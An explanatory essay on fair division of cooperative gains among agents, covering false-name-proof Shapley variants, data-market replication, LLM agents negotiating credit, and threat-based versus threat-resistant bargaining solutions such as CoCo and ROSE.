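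In *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (2008), Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy. They compute the Shapley value of every skill on the list as if all of them were present, then divide the actual team's earnings among its declared skills in proportion to those values. For skills a, b and c, the proportions are 4 to 1 to 1. An agent with b and c gets 1/3 of the earnings for declaring both and 1/5 for declaring only b, so it has no reason to hide c.

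But these shares can depend on skills that nobody on the team has. If only a and b are present, each is useless without the other, yet a gets 4/5. The scheme also assumes that each skill belongs to a single agent, which is doubtful when owners can copy software.

### When agents can copy what they contribute

Copying creates a similar problem in markets for training data. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) considers two sellers with identical data, who each get half the revenue under the Shapley value. If one of them lists a second copy, that seller's share rises to 2/3, although the copy adds nothing. The paper therefore calls Shapley fairness "inadequate for freely replicable goods".

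*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) shows that two related measures don't reward such copying in markets where copies are redundant and new data adds less value the more data there already is. One of them, the leave-one-out value, pays each seller the value that would be lost without that seller's data. Here both sellers would get nothing, even before any copying, because either one's data would be enough.

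The Banzhaf value averages a seller's contribution over all coalitions instead of all orders. Under it, the two sellers get half the revenue each, and after the copying each of the three listings gets a quarter. The copier still gets half in total, but its rival drops to a quarter, and a quarter of the revenue is left over. If the marketplace distributes the leftover quarter in proportion to the other payments, the copier gets 2/3 again.

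Burnat and Davidson group near-identical data and treat each group as a single participant. In a simulated market with eight providers, a provider that copied its data and spread the copies over false names collected 1.74 times its honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, but only 0.96 times with grouping.

A provider that divided its data among three names, without copying any of it, collected about 1.6 times its honest payment with or without grouping. A looser standard of similarity raised the figure to 1.84 because it grouped unrelated providers together. C's split in the 90-dollar example is also a division without copying. C1 and C2 do different work, so the split could be detected only with evidence about who owns them.

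### When agents can copy the reward

Sometimes the agents share a trained model instead of money. Each agent can have a full copy, so the shares don't have to add up to a fixed total. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) argues that Shapley's axioms don't capture fairness in this situation and proposes replacements.

Some of the new axioms make the scheme workable. Rewards can't be negative. No agent gets a better model than its coalition can train, and at least one member gets the best model the coalition can train. No agent does worse than it would alone, and an agent outside the coalition gets the model it could train by itself.

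The other axioms concern fairness. An agent whose data never helps gets nothing and doesn't affect anyone else's reward. Equal contributors get equal rewards, larger contributors get more, and an agent gets more if its data improves enough to raise the quality of the coalition's model. The main addition is "balanced reciprocity", which requires any two agents to gain equally from each other's participation. If more data never makes a model worse, this axiom and two of the practical ones (at least one agent gets the best model, and outsiders get what they could train alone) determine every reward and imply the remaining axioms.

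Suppose the figures from the 90-dollar example measure the quality of a model instead of earnings. The mechanism starts with small coalitions and works up:

1. With only two agents, A and B would each get a model of quality 60, A and C would each get one of quality 30, and B and C would get nothing useful.
2. With all three, A gets the best model, of quality 90. Without B it would have had 30, so it gains 60 from B's participation.
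3. B would have nothing without A, so it must also gain 60, and it gets a model of quality 60.
4. A gains 30 from C's participation, so C gets a model of quality 30.

C can't profit here by splitting in two, because C1 and C2 would each get a model of quality 30 and their owner has no use for a second copy.

An earlier scheme by Sim and colleagues (2020) scales up the Shapley values until the largest contributor gets the best model. It can give the same result in this example, but not in general. If three agents' data are worth 1, 2 and 3 and these values add up, straightforward scaling gives rewards of 2, 4 and 6, whereas balanced reciprocity requires 3, 5 and 6.

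One obvious objection is that giving B and C worse models is wasteful. They could have the best model without making A worse off, so the split isn't Pareto-efficient unless the agents compete with each other. Filter and colleagues accept this because giving everyone the best model would leave no room to reward contribution. Agents that get the best model regardless of what they contribute also have little reason to supply good data.

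But the mechanism can make an agent worse off when another joins. In one of Filter and colleagues' examples, an agent's reward drops from 7 to 5 when a fourth agent arrives, although the best model's quality stays at 9. The others no longer depend on that agent as much, so it has a reason to keep newcomers out.

The same three researchers also proposed measuring an agent's contribution as the percentage by which it raises a coalition's value. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) defines this contribution as v(S ∪ {i})/v(S) − 1. Raising a model's accuracy from 10 to 20 percent then counts for more than raising it from 80 to 92 percent, although the second increase is larger in percentage points.

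Like Shapley's, the rule averages these contributions over all orders. It then gives agent i a reward of (φᵢ/φₘₐₓ)^ρ times the quality of the best model, where φₘₐₓ is the largest contribution and the designer chooses ρ between 0 and 1. When ρ is 1, rewards are proportional to contributions, and lower values bring everyone closer to the best model. A low enough ρ ensures that no contributor does worse than it would alone.

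The rule has trouble with coalitions that start from zero, because a percentage gain from zero is undefined. Filter and colleagues count it as no gain. In the example, A only joins coalitions worth nothing, so it gets nothing while B gets the best model, even though no coalition can train a useful model without A.

Filter and colleagues report that weaker contributors did better under the ratio rule in a simulation with seven agents, but this isn't always true. Suppose two agents' data are worth 1 and 2 alone and 2.24 together. With ρ = 1, the weaker agent gets 0.86 under ordinary scaling and 0.22 under the ratio rule.

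Still, if every agent's data is worth something on its own, the ratio rule and ordinary scaling both satisfy all the adapted fairness axioms except balanced reciprocity. Two developers could therefore accept all of those axioms but disagree about how good a model each should get.

### Language-model agents that negotiate by contribution

In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents negotiate their rewards instead of leaving the calculation to a central authority. Before acting, each agent estimates what the team could earn and judges whether its planned action would help or harm the others. It asks for payment if the action would help them and offers compensation if it would harm them. The agents use a fixed message format to announce actions, propose transfers with reasons, and accept, reject or counter each other's proposals.

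After the task, each agent adds up the team's total reward, estimates what the team would have earned without its help, and uses that estimate to argue for a share.

Despite the method's name, this last step computes the leave-one-out value, not the Shapley value. The formula averages over all coalitions, but it uses the agent's contribution to the full team every time. In the 90-dollar example, the agents would claim 90, 60 and 30 dollars and then have to negotiate how to reduce those claims.

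Hua and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In one, Escape Room, an agent can pull a lever at a cost of 1, which lets the other through a door for a reward of 10. The Shapley value splits the net gain of 9 equally, so the agent at the door should pay the other 5.50. Agents that couldn't negotiate consistently failed, and those with ordinary negotiation succeeded only sometimes. Agents that used only the method's pre-task reasoning cooperated, but often split the gain unfairly. The full method produced nearly equal payoffs. Nash's rule would also recommend an equal split here, so this result isn't evidence for the Shapley value over Nash's rule.

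Raid Battle is harder. Four agents have ten turns to defeat a boss. An attack earns an agent 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the boss's attacks earns only 0.5, so each agent has an incentive to attack. The damage figures appear to cover three runs at each of three difficulty levels. They imply that agents using the full method defeated the boss in eight of the nine runs, while agents using ordinary negotiation never did.

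Hua and colleagues also compared the agents' negotiated shares with the shares they expected from each agent's contribution. These expected shares were all between 22 and 30 percent, so even an equal split would have come close. The table shows the largest gap for any agent, in percentage points:

| Boss's health | Reasoning before the task only | Full method | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
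| 2,500 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 3,000 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The full method came closest at every level, but at the middle level it barely improved on giving everyone 25 percent.

The third environment, ChatDev, simulates a software company. Six agents, in roles from chief executive to programmer, built a body-mass calculator and a painting program. Hua and colleagues compared each agent's negotiated share with a range based on its output of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For the painting program, no share was more than 3.8 percentage points outside its range.

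The calculator's results were worse. The programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and the chief technology officer made two decisions, but each got 25 percent. The programmer's range was about 31 to 47 percent, and the chief technology officer's was about 5 to 12 percent. The programmer's main argument in the negotiations was "Without me, no app exists". Agents in other necessary roles can make the same argument, which is why the leave-one-out values added up to 180 dollars.

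### The cost of measuring contributions

Leave-one-out is popular because the computation needed for the exact Shapley value grows quickly with the number of agents. The calculation uses the earnings of every possible coalition, and three agents can form 7 coalitions, ten can form 1,023 and thirty can form more than a billion. With language models, finding a coalition's earnings usually means running the task again without some of the agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which uses credit for contributions to train teams of agents, therefore removes only one agent at a time.

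A second shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. A's contribution in the 90-dollar example varies from 0 to 90 depending on the order, so an estimate from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 4 dollars. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns altogether. A language model traces each scored point in the team's answer back to the work that supports it. If one agent finds a piece of evidence and another writes the answer from it, the two share the credit. An agent that merely rephrased the evidence gets none if nobody used its version. They compared this method with others on 50 medical questions, each of which three agents answered together:

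| Method | Model calls per question | Rank correlation with exact values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 95.9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.8 | 0.58 | 15.1 |
| A model judges the whole exchange | 13.7 | 0.48 | 12.9 |
| Tracing | 13.7 | 0.81 | 6.6 |

Tracing used 85.7 percent fewer calls than the exact calculation and was the most accurate of the three shortcuts. But the agents in this test worked independently, and that is when tracing should match the Shapley value best. Jiang and colleagues point out that when agents build on each other's work, what a coalition earns can depend on who acts first and who reads whose output, as well as on who its members are.

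*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) likewise emphasises that an agent's contribution depends on which others are present, and treats the Shapley value as one possible average. More computing power would make that average faster to calculate, but would not be evidence that it is the right one.

### When outsiders affect what a coalition can earn

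The calculations in the 90-dollar example assume that A and B can earn 60 dollars without C, whatever C does. Yokoo and colleagues state this assumption. It causes little trouble when one company owns all the agents, because the company can switch C off and see what A and B produce, but the shares are then mostly bookkeeping.

If the agents have different principals, C may not stay idle when the others exclude it. Suppose it would compete with A and B and reduce their earnings from 60 to 40 dollars. Using 40 in the formula raises C's share from 15 to 21.67 dollars and lowers A's to 41.67 and B's to 26.67. C's work for the full team is no better than before, so it gets more only because it could reduce the others' earnings if excluded.

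One reply is that C deserves nothing for refraining from harm, so the formula should still use 60. But A and B can't count on earning 60 if they exclude C, so they may have to offer it more than 15 to keep it on the team. Figures other than 40 are also possible, because C might compete only when that is profitable, or take losses to improve its bargaining position.

Different assumptions about outsiders lead to different shares, and Shapley's axioms don't determine which assumption to use. The CoCo value bases shares on how each coalition would fare in a fight with the outsiders, while the many-player ROSE value is meant to keep agents from gaining by making such threats.

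## Splitting by bargaining strength: the CoCo value

When talks fail, one party's actions can still hurt the others, as C could hurt A and B by competing with them. On one view, a split will last only if it reflects how each side would fare without a deal.

John Nash built this into his theory in 1953, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. Each party first commits to a fallback, the action it will take if they reach no agreement. The two fallbacks determine the disagreement point, and the parties apply Nash's original rule from there. Nash called the fallbacks threats, although a fallback can be as harmless as selling to someone else.

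Suppose the parties can pay each other. Together they can earn at most M dollars, and their fallbacks would give them a₀ and b₀. Nash's rule splits the surplus equally, so A gets

a₀ + (M − a₀ − b₀)/2 = M/2 + (a₀ − b₀)/2.

A can't change M, so A wants the gap a₀ − b₀ to be as large as possible, and B wants it as small as possible. A fallback that would cost A 10 dollars and B 30 dollars if carried out raises A's share by 10 dollars.

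Choosing fallbacks is therefore a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a definite value, so the split is definite too. The value is the average result that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding.

### Separating cooperation from competition

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, gave this solution a simple formula and a name, the cooperative-competitive or CoCo value. For two players, Alice and Bob, let A be Alice's payoff in a given outcome and B be Bob's. The formula splits their game into two:

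- In the common-interest game, both players get (A + B)/2.
- In the zero-sum game, Alice gets (A − B)/2 and Bob gets (B − A)/2.

The two parts add up to the original payoffs. A player's CoCo value is the best payoff in the common-interest game plus that player's value in the zero-sum game.

In a variation on one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, Bob and Alice each sell hot dogs at either the beach or the airport. The beach has twice as many customers, and Alice earns twice as much from each customer as Bob does. If they choose the same place, they share its customers.

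| Bob | Alice | Bob's payoff | Alice's payoff | Common-interest payoff (each) | Bob's zero-sum payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | Beach | 50 | 100 | 75 | −25 |
| Beach | Airport | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Airport | Beach | 50 | 200 | 125 | −75 |
| Airport | Airport | 25 | 50 | 37.5 | −12.5 |

The best common-interest payoff is 125 each, with Bob at the airport and Alice at the beach. In the zero-sum game, both do better at the beach whatever the other does, so Bob gets −25 and Alice gets 25. Adding these payoffs gives CoCo values of 100 for Bob and 150 for Alice. To reach them, Bob goes to the airport and Alice pays him 50.

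When Alice is at the beach, Bob earns 50 wherever he goes, so he has no reason of his own to avoid her. If he joined her, she would lose 100, so she pays him half of that to stay away.

Not every threat has this effect. Kalai and Kalai compare two games in which only player 1 has a choice. In both games, one option gives both players a payoff of 2, and the other leaves player 2 with nothing. Choosing the harmful option still gives player 1 a payoff of 2 in the first game but a heavy loss in the second.

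A common alternative to CoCo gives each player its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself, plus half of what remains. That method gives player 1 3 units and player 2 1 unit in both games. CoCo gives the same split in the first game but gives each player 2 units in the second, because carrying out the threat would hurt player 1 more than player 2.

### Why extra options must not hurt

Kalai and Kalai proved that CoCo is the only rule for two-player games with side payments that satisfies six axioms:

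- Pareto efficiency: the players' values add up to the most they could earn together.
- Shift invariance: a fixed bonus in every outcome raises a player's value by the same amount and doesn't affect the other player's.
- Payoff dominance: a player who does better than the other in every outcome gets at least as high a value.
- Redundant actions: adding an action that only duplicates a random mix of existing ones changes nothing.
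- Action monotonicity: losing an action never raises a player's value.
- Information monotonicity: losing information never raises a player's value.

If both players know all the payoffs, the first five are enough, as the hot-dog game shows. If we subtract 100 from each of Bob's payoffs and 150 from each of Alice's, the highest possible total becomes 0. By shift invariance, we then only need to show that both players' values are 0.

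1. Give Alice a new option that leaves both players with 0, whatever Bob does. The highest total is still 0. By action monotonicity, Alice's value can't fall, so Bob's can't rise.
2. Take away Bob's option of going to the airport. By action monotonicity, his value again can't rise.
3. Bob now gets −50 if Alice joins him at the beach, and 0 otherwise. Alice gets −50 at either place and 0 from her new option. Bob never does worse than Alice, so by payoff dominance his value is at least as high as hers. (A tiny bonus for Bob takes care of the ties.) Their values add up to 0, so his is at least 0.

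Neither change could raise Bob's value, so it was at least 0 before the changes. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that Alice's value was also at least 0. Since the two values add up to 0, both are exactly 0.

The proof relies mainly on action monotonicity, which allows it to remove all of a player's options except the best competitive one. If that option is a random mix of actions, the proof first adds the mix as an action of its own. The axiom predates CoCo. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of compromise between agents that cannot communicate, lists it among the axioms Nash used in 1953.

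Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If one waters it, that neighbour gains 1 and the other gains 5. CoCo gives them 3 each, so one waters and the other pays 2. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the other would still water the lawn to gain 1, so the neighbour with the broken sprinkler might expect to gain 5 without paying. But then both neighbours would have a reason to break their own sprinklers first. Under CoCo they still get 3 each, so neither gains by breaking a sprinkler.

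This defence depends on who owns the lawn. If it belongs to one neighbour and the other just enjoys looking at it, Kalai and Kalai concede that charging for the view may seem unfair.

The information axiom extends the rule to players who know different things. In Kalai and Kalai's version of the hot-dog game, demand at the beach depends on the weather. If only the stronger seller sees a forecast, that seller's value rises from 145 to 175 and the other's falls from 95 to 85. The forecast raises their combined value, but it also gives the stronger seller an advantage if the two compete.

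In a sale with private values, the rule gives each side half the profit, provided both can check the seller's costs and the buyer's revenue afterwards. This avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result for some business deals. It wouldn't help with a painting, because nobody else can verify how much the buyer enjoys it.

### Harsanyi's general solution

In 1963 the economist John Harsanyi published a solution for any number of parties. When the parties can pay each other, it works like the Shapley value, except that each coalition's earnings are what it would get in a contest against everyone outside it, with each side trying to maximise its own total minus the other side's. With only two parties, his solution gives the CoCo value.

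The method determines what to assume about C in the 90-dollar example. Suppose again that competition from C would cut A and B's earnings from 60 dollars to 40, but that competing costs C 5 dollars. Competing would reduce the gap between the two sides from 60 dollars to 45, so C would compete in the imagined fight. C's share rises from 15 dollars to 20, while A gets 42.50 and B gets 27.50. If competing cost C more than 20 dollars, competing would widen the gap, so C would not compete and the shares of A, B and C would stay at 45, 30 and 15 dollars.

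Harsanyi also covered parties who can't pay each other. Near any efficient outcome, a small gain for one party means a loss for another. We can weight each party's utility so that these small gains and losses cancel out, and then treat weighted utility as an imaginary currency. The solutions are the outcomes at which the CoCo value in this currency calls for no payments, since the parties couldn't make them.

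In the earlier computing-time problem, if A has three quarters of the time, a little more for A raises A's utility as fast as it lowers B's, so the weights are equal. A's payoff is 0.75 and B's is 0.5, so A would have to pay B 0.125 to even them out. At Nash's split, A has two thirds of the time and B's weight is 1.155 times A's. Both weighted payoffs are then 0.667, so no payment is due.

Harsanyi's method gives the Nash solution when the only alternative to a deal is a fixed disagreement point. The units of utility don't matter, because doubling B's utilities halves B's weight.

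The three rules therefore fit into one framework, but that framework isn't the only way to extend CoCo. Kalai and Kalai point out that several earlier solutions, including Nash's and one by Howard Raiffa, give the same answer when the parties can pay each other. Without payments, their answers differ because they build on different bargaining solutions, such as Nash's and Kalai–Smorodinsky. Harsanyi noted that his own method may give more than one answer when there are three or more parties who can't pay each other.

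Rachmilevitch's *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) strengthens the case for Nash's rule as the natural extension. It splits bargaining solutions into cooperative and competitive parts and derives a "coco axiom". Nash's rule is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies this axiom. Someone who rejects independence of irrelevant alternatives but finds the coco axiom convincing could therefore still arrive at Nash's rule.

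### Threats to leave as a group

Harsanyi's solution rewards parties for what they could do in coalitions that never form. The solution in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) maximises the product of the individual gains, as Nash's rule does, but a group's option to leave affects the result only if its members would otherwise use it. They would leave only if every member would get more in the breakaway group, which would divide its own earnings by the same rule.

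In the original 90-dollar team, the rule gives each agent 30 dollars. A and B could leave with 60, but they would split it equally and gain nothing. If they could earn 70 without C, they would get 35 each by leaving. To prevent this, the team needs to give only one of them 35, because the other can't leave with the 70 alone. The remaining two agents get 27.50 each. The rule can therefore treat A and B differently, even though either could have received the 35.

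Vohra and Ray also show that bargaining power can make an efficient agreement impossible. In one of their examples, three identical countries can cooperate to reduce pollution. Full cooperation is worth about 3.46 to each country, but a country that leaves while the other two continue to cooperate gets about 3.50. No division of the gains can give all three that much, so at least one will leave. CoCo avoids this problem by assuming efficiency as an axiom, and with only two parties, neither can leave behind a coalition that continues to cooperate.

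### The destruction button

Suppose Bob gets a button that reduces Alice's payoff by 100 and leaves his own unchanged. Pressing it raises Bob's payoff in the zero-sum game by 50 in every outcome, so the game's value to him rises from −25 to 25. The CoCo values are now 150 for Bob and 100 for Alice. They still sell hot dogs in the same places and Bob never presses the button, but Alice now pays him 100 instead of 50.

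The button produces nothing, yet Bob would pay up to 50 for it. Alice could restore the old values by getting a button that destroys 100 of Bob's payoff. If each button costs 30, both players have a reason to buy one, and they end up with 70 and 120 instead of 100 and 150. CoCo is efficient once the players' options are fixed, but it can encourage them to waste money on new ones.

CoCo guarantees each player at least its maximin payoff, but this protects Alice very little, because the button reduces her maximin payoff from 100 to 0. Threats can even leave a party worse off than if nobody had negotiated. In an example from Treutlein without side payments, both parties get 3 if they simply pursue their own interests, but one can lower the other's payoff by 6 while lowering its own by only 1. Under Nash's 1953 solution, the threatened party gets 2.5 and the other gets 4.75.

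Treutlein raises two objections to basing agreements on threats. The first is that people often can't credibly commit to actions they would later regret. This objection might not apply to AI agents, if they can make commitments that others can verify. The second is that a rational agent should refuse to give in to coercion, and so shouldn't use the other side's threat as the starting point for dividing the gains. McClennen (2012), in *Rational cooperation*, criticises Nash and Harsanyi's theory more generally, doubting that a theory based on how people act when they don't cooperate can realise all the gains from cooperation.

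Defenders of CoCo can reply that the button gives Bob real power, and that an agreement that ignores this won't last. If Bob can hurt Alice without losing anything himself, he has little reason to respect a split that treats him as harmless. They can also argue that the example seems repugnant partly because people already live under agreements that forbid such threats. If a law fined Bob 100 for pressing the button, he would lose as much as Alice by pressing it, and CoCo would give him nothing extra for the button.

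Kalai and Kalai support the claim of stability with a voluntary arbitration procedure. If both players take part, they choose the most profitable actions and split the total equally, and one pays the other a fixed amount based on the zero-sum game. If either refuses, they play the original game, and the player who agreed uses its best competitive strategy. Neither can gain by refusing. In the button example, Alice gets 100 by taking part, but if she refuses, Bob joins her at the beach and presses the button, leaving her with 0.

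But the old split of 100 for Bob and 150 for Alice passes the same test. If Bob rejects it and Alice stays at the beach, he earns only 50, whether or not he presses the button. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that games with binding contracts usually have many equilibria, and offer their axioms for choosing among them. So stability doesn't require Alice to give Bob more because he has the button. He can get 150 only if she expects him to press it and gives in. Rules such as the ROSE value are meant to keep that kind of pressure from affecting the split.

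## Splitting so that threats do not pay: the ROSE value

Alice could refuse to pay for Bob's button, and if Bob expects that, he has no reason to buy one. But an agent that refuses every split it considers unfair will also lose deals with honest agents whose idea of fairness differs slightly from its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and decision theory, proposed refusing unfair offers just often enough that the other agent is no better off making them.

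Suppose two players split 10 dollars in the Ultimatum Game, and the responder considers 5 dollars each fair. If the proposer offers 4 dollars and keeps 6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5 dollars and would have done better with an even offer. In general, the responder accepts an offer that leaves the proposer k dollars with a probability just under 5/k, and the margin grows as the offers get worse. The reference page *Ultimatum Game* explains this rule and also gives acceptance rates from an experiment with people:

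| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average | People's acceptance | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | 100% | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 dollars | just under 83% | just under 5 | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 dollars | just under 71% | just under 5 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 dollars | just under 63% | just under 5 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 dollar | just under 56% | just under 5 | 20% | 1.80 |

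People punish low offers much more than the rule requires. This may be reasonable, because some responders are too lenient. If most responders accept 3 dollars 70 percent of the time, the proposer expects 4.90 from them, slightly less than the 5 dollars from an even split. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts 3 dollars 90 percent of the time, offering everyone 3 dollars earns the proposer more on average than offering 5.

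The rule also costs the responder money. An offer of 4 dollars is worth only about 3.33 dollars on average, because one time in six the responder refuses and both players get nothing. *Probabilistic Negotiation* reproduces a classroom scene from Yudkowsky's fiction in which teachers warn children not to treat these refusals as retaliation, since a low offer may be an honest mistake.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) applies the rule to threats in general. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and each can swerve. Suppose a crash costs each driver 100, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each. If one driver commits to going straight, the other should swerve 97 percent of the time. The committed driver then expects 1.85, less than the 2 from the coin toss.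 They crash 3 percent of the time, rather than every time as they would if the other driver never gave in.

This calculation requires knowing what the other side stands to gain, and it assumes a single, final offer. A proposer who can make a second offer could open with 1 dollar, which the responder accepts 5/9 of the time, and offer 5 dollars if refused. That earns the proposer 7.22 dollars on average and leaves the responder 2.78. Samin suggests that the responder turn down all of such a proposer's early offers, explain the rule, and apply it only to the last one. But a proposer may also improve an offer for innocent reasons, such as a deal with someone else falling through, and the responder often can't tell the difference.

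### Deals between agents with different ideas of fairness

The idea behind the rule first appeared in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In its example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each gets a total payoff of 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent considers 12 each fair, but the other thinks it deserves 13 and its partner 11.

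If the first agent accepts 11 while the other gets 13, it gives others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. If it refuses everything but 12 each, both may end up with 8. Yudkowsky suggests that the first agent could accept 10 if the other gets 11. The other agent then gets less than the 12 it could have accepted, so it gains nothing by demanding more. An agent following this principle accepts less than its fair share only when the other side also gets less than a fair share.

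In the discussion that followed, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each agent what the other considers its fair share, here 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But an agent's idea of fairness then affects only the other's payoff, so it loses nothing by making extreme demands. A little spite or carelessness could waste most of the gains. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by slightly reducing the payoff of any agent that demands too much.

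*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) develops the principle into a general procedure, nonexploited bargaining. Each agent has a set of outcomes it considers non-exploitative. The agents consider only the outcomes in every agent's set and choose one that is Pareto-efficient among them.

The procedure would fail if no combination of actions belonged to every agent's set, so it places three conditions on the sets. Whatever the others do, an agent must have at least one response that it would accept as non-exploitative. If it accepts two responses, it must also accept any random mix of them. Its acceptable responses also can't jump when the others change their behaviour slightly. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination of actions belongs to every set.

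Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, the procedure makes both cooperate, and each gets 1. Now suppose each thinks that it should cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each caps the other's payoff at 0.8 and lowers the cap by 0.1 for every unit that its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each a payoff u with u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), or about 0.77. Their self-serving ideas of fairness reduce their gains by almost a quarter but don't eliminate them.

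Both versions take each agent's idea of fairness as given. If Alice and Bob use the CoCo value as their idea of fairness, Bob's button still gains him as much as before, because the larger payment to him is fair by that standard. They need an idea of fairness that doesn't reward threats.

### Fallbacks that a party would want to carry out

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, traces CoCo's weakness to action monotonicity, the axiom that losing an action never raises a player's value. The game of Chicken shows why one might reject this axiom. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel does well because any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone installs a wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, Alice might pay a neighbour whose machine unavoidably harms her, but she need not pay one who could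 easily avoid harming her.

Under CoCo, Bob picks a fallback because it hurts Alice, and he would regret it if the talks failed. Diffractor first tried requiring the fallback to be a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal, like a traffic light, assigns each player an action and neither can gain by deviating. The players then split equally whatever they gain over this fallback. Such a fallback can't include Bob pressing a destruction button that costs him even a cent, because he would do better not to press it.

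But a game can have many correlated equilibria. The hot-dog game has three in which the players don't randomise: both at the beach, only Alice at the beach, and only Bob at the beach. If the players split the gains over each fallback equally, Bob gets 100, 50 and 125 respectively, so they would have to bargain over which equilibrium to use as the fallback. With more than two players, it also isn't clear whether the players outside a coalition should act as one team or separately when we work out what the coalition could earn.

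### When one side can only pay

In September 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It is easiest to understand when only one player has a choice of actions. Suppose Bob decides when to run a noisy machine beside Alice's hotel, and Alice can only pay him:

| Bob's choice | Bob's payoff | Alice's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it by day | 30 | 60 | 90 |
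| Run it at night | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Run it at night with a siren on | 40 | −90 | −50 |

Running the machine by day gives Alice and Bob the largest total, but running it at night is worth 10 dollars more to Bob. Under ROSE, Alice pays him 10 dollars (plus perhaps a cent) to run it by day. Bob gets 40 dollars, the most he could have earned by ignoring Alice, and Alice keeps the remaining 50. CoCo would give Bob 110 and Alice −20, because he could turn on the siren.

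ROSE gives Bob almost the same amount whether he slightly likes or slightly dislikes the siren, 40 dollars in one case and 40.01 in the other. Another method, which may seem fairer, assumes that Bob would do whatever he likes best if the talks failed, and then splits the gain from an agreement equally. If Bob slightly dislikes the siren, his favourite choice is the night without it, and he gets about 60 dollars. If he likes it by even a cent, his favourite choice includes it, and he gets about 110. Diffractor rejects this method because a tiny change in preferences shouldn't shift so much money.

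When Alice can only pay, ROSE is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. Three of them are familiar from CoCo: efficiency, redundant actions and action monotonicity (needed only for Bob). The other two are:

- Guaranteed payoffs: each player gets at least its maximin payoff.
- Threat resistance: giving Bob free ways to destroy payoffs changes nothing.

The proof starts with an easier game and turns it into the real one:

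1. Suppose Bob can only run the machine by day or press a new button that gives him 40 and Alice 50. Bob can guarantee himself 40, and Alice gets at least 50 whatever he does. The largest total is 90, so the only possible answer is 40 and 50.
2. Let Bob destroy any amount of either player's payoff for free. By threat resistance, the answer stays the same.
3. Add the two night options. Bob could already get the same payoffs by pressing the new button and then destroying 40 or 140 of Alice's payoff, so these options are redundant and change nothing.
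4. Remove the new button and the power to destroy. Bob has lost actions, so he can't get more than 40. But he can still earn 40 by working at night, so he gets exactly 40. By efficiency, Alice gets 50.

Bob's options are now the original three, so 40 and 50 is the answer to the real game.

### When both sides can act

In the general two-player game, Diffractor imagines that one side moves first and commits to a strategy. The other side then does whatever is best for itself, unless the first pays it to do something else.

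Suppose Bob moves first. For each strategy he might commit to, find the largest total the players could then reach, and subtract the most Alice could then get by pursuing her own interests. The difference is what Bob can keep after paying Alice just enough to cooperate. Let E_B be the largest such difference over all his strategies, and let E_A be the corresponding figure for Alice. If M is the largest total in the whole game, then

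Bob's ROSE value = M/2 + (E_B − E_A)/2,

and Alice's is M/2 + (E_A − E_B)/2. The formula resembles CoCo's, but it compares how much each side could extract by moving first instead of how they would fare in a fight.

In the hot-dog game, suppose Bob commits to the beach. Alice then earns 100 wherever she goes, and the best total is 200, which they reach if she goes to the airport, so Bob can extract 100. He could extract only 50 by committing to the airport, and randomizing between the two doesn't help. If Alice commits to the beach, Bob earns 50 wherever he goes and the best total is 250, so she can extract 200. The ROSE values are therefore 125 − 50 = 75 for Bob and 125 + 50 = 175 for Alice. She goes to the beach, he goes to the airport, and she pays him 25, half as much as under CoCo.

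Now suppose Bob has the button that destroys 100 of Alice's payoff. If he commits to going to the beach and pressing it, Alice gets 0 wherever she goes, but the best total also falls from 200 to 100, so Bob can still extract only 100. The button doesn't change what Alice can extract either, because Bob gains nothing by pressing it. The values stay at 75 and 175, so Bob has no reason to buy a button and Alice has no reason to buy one in defence.

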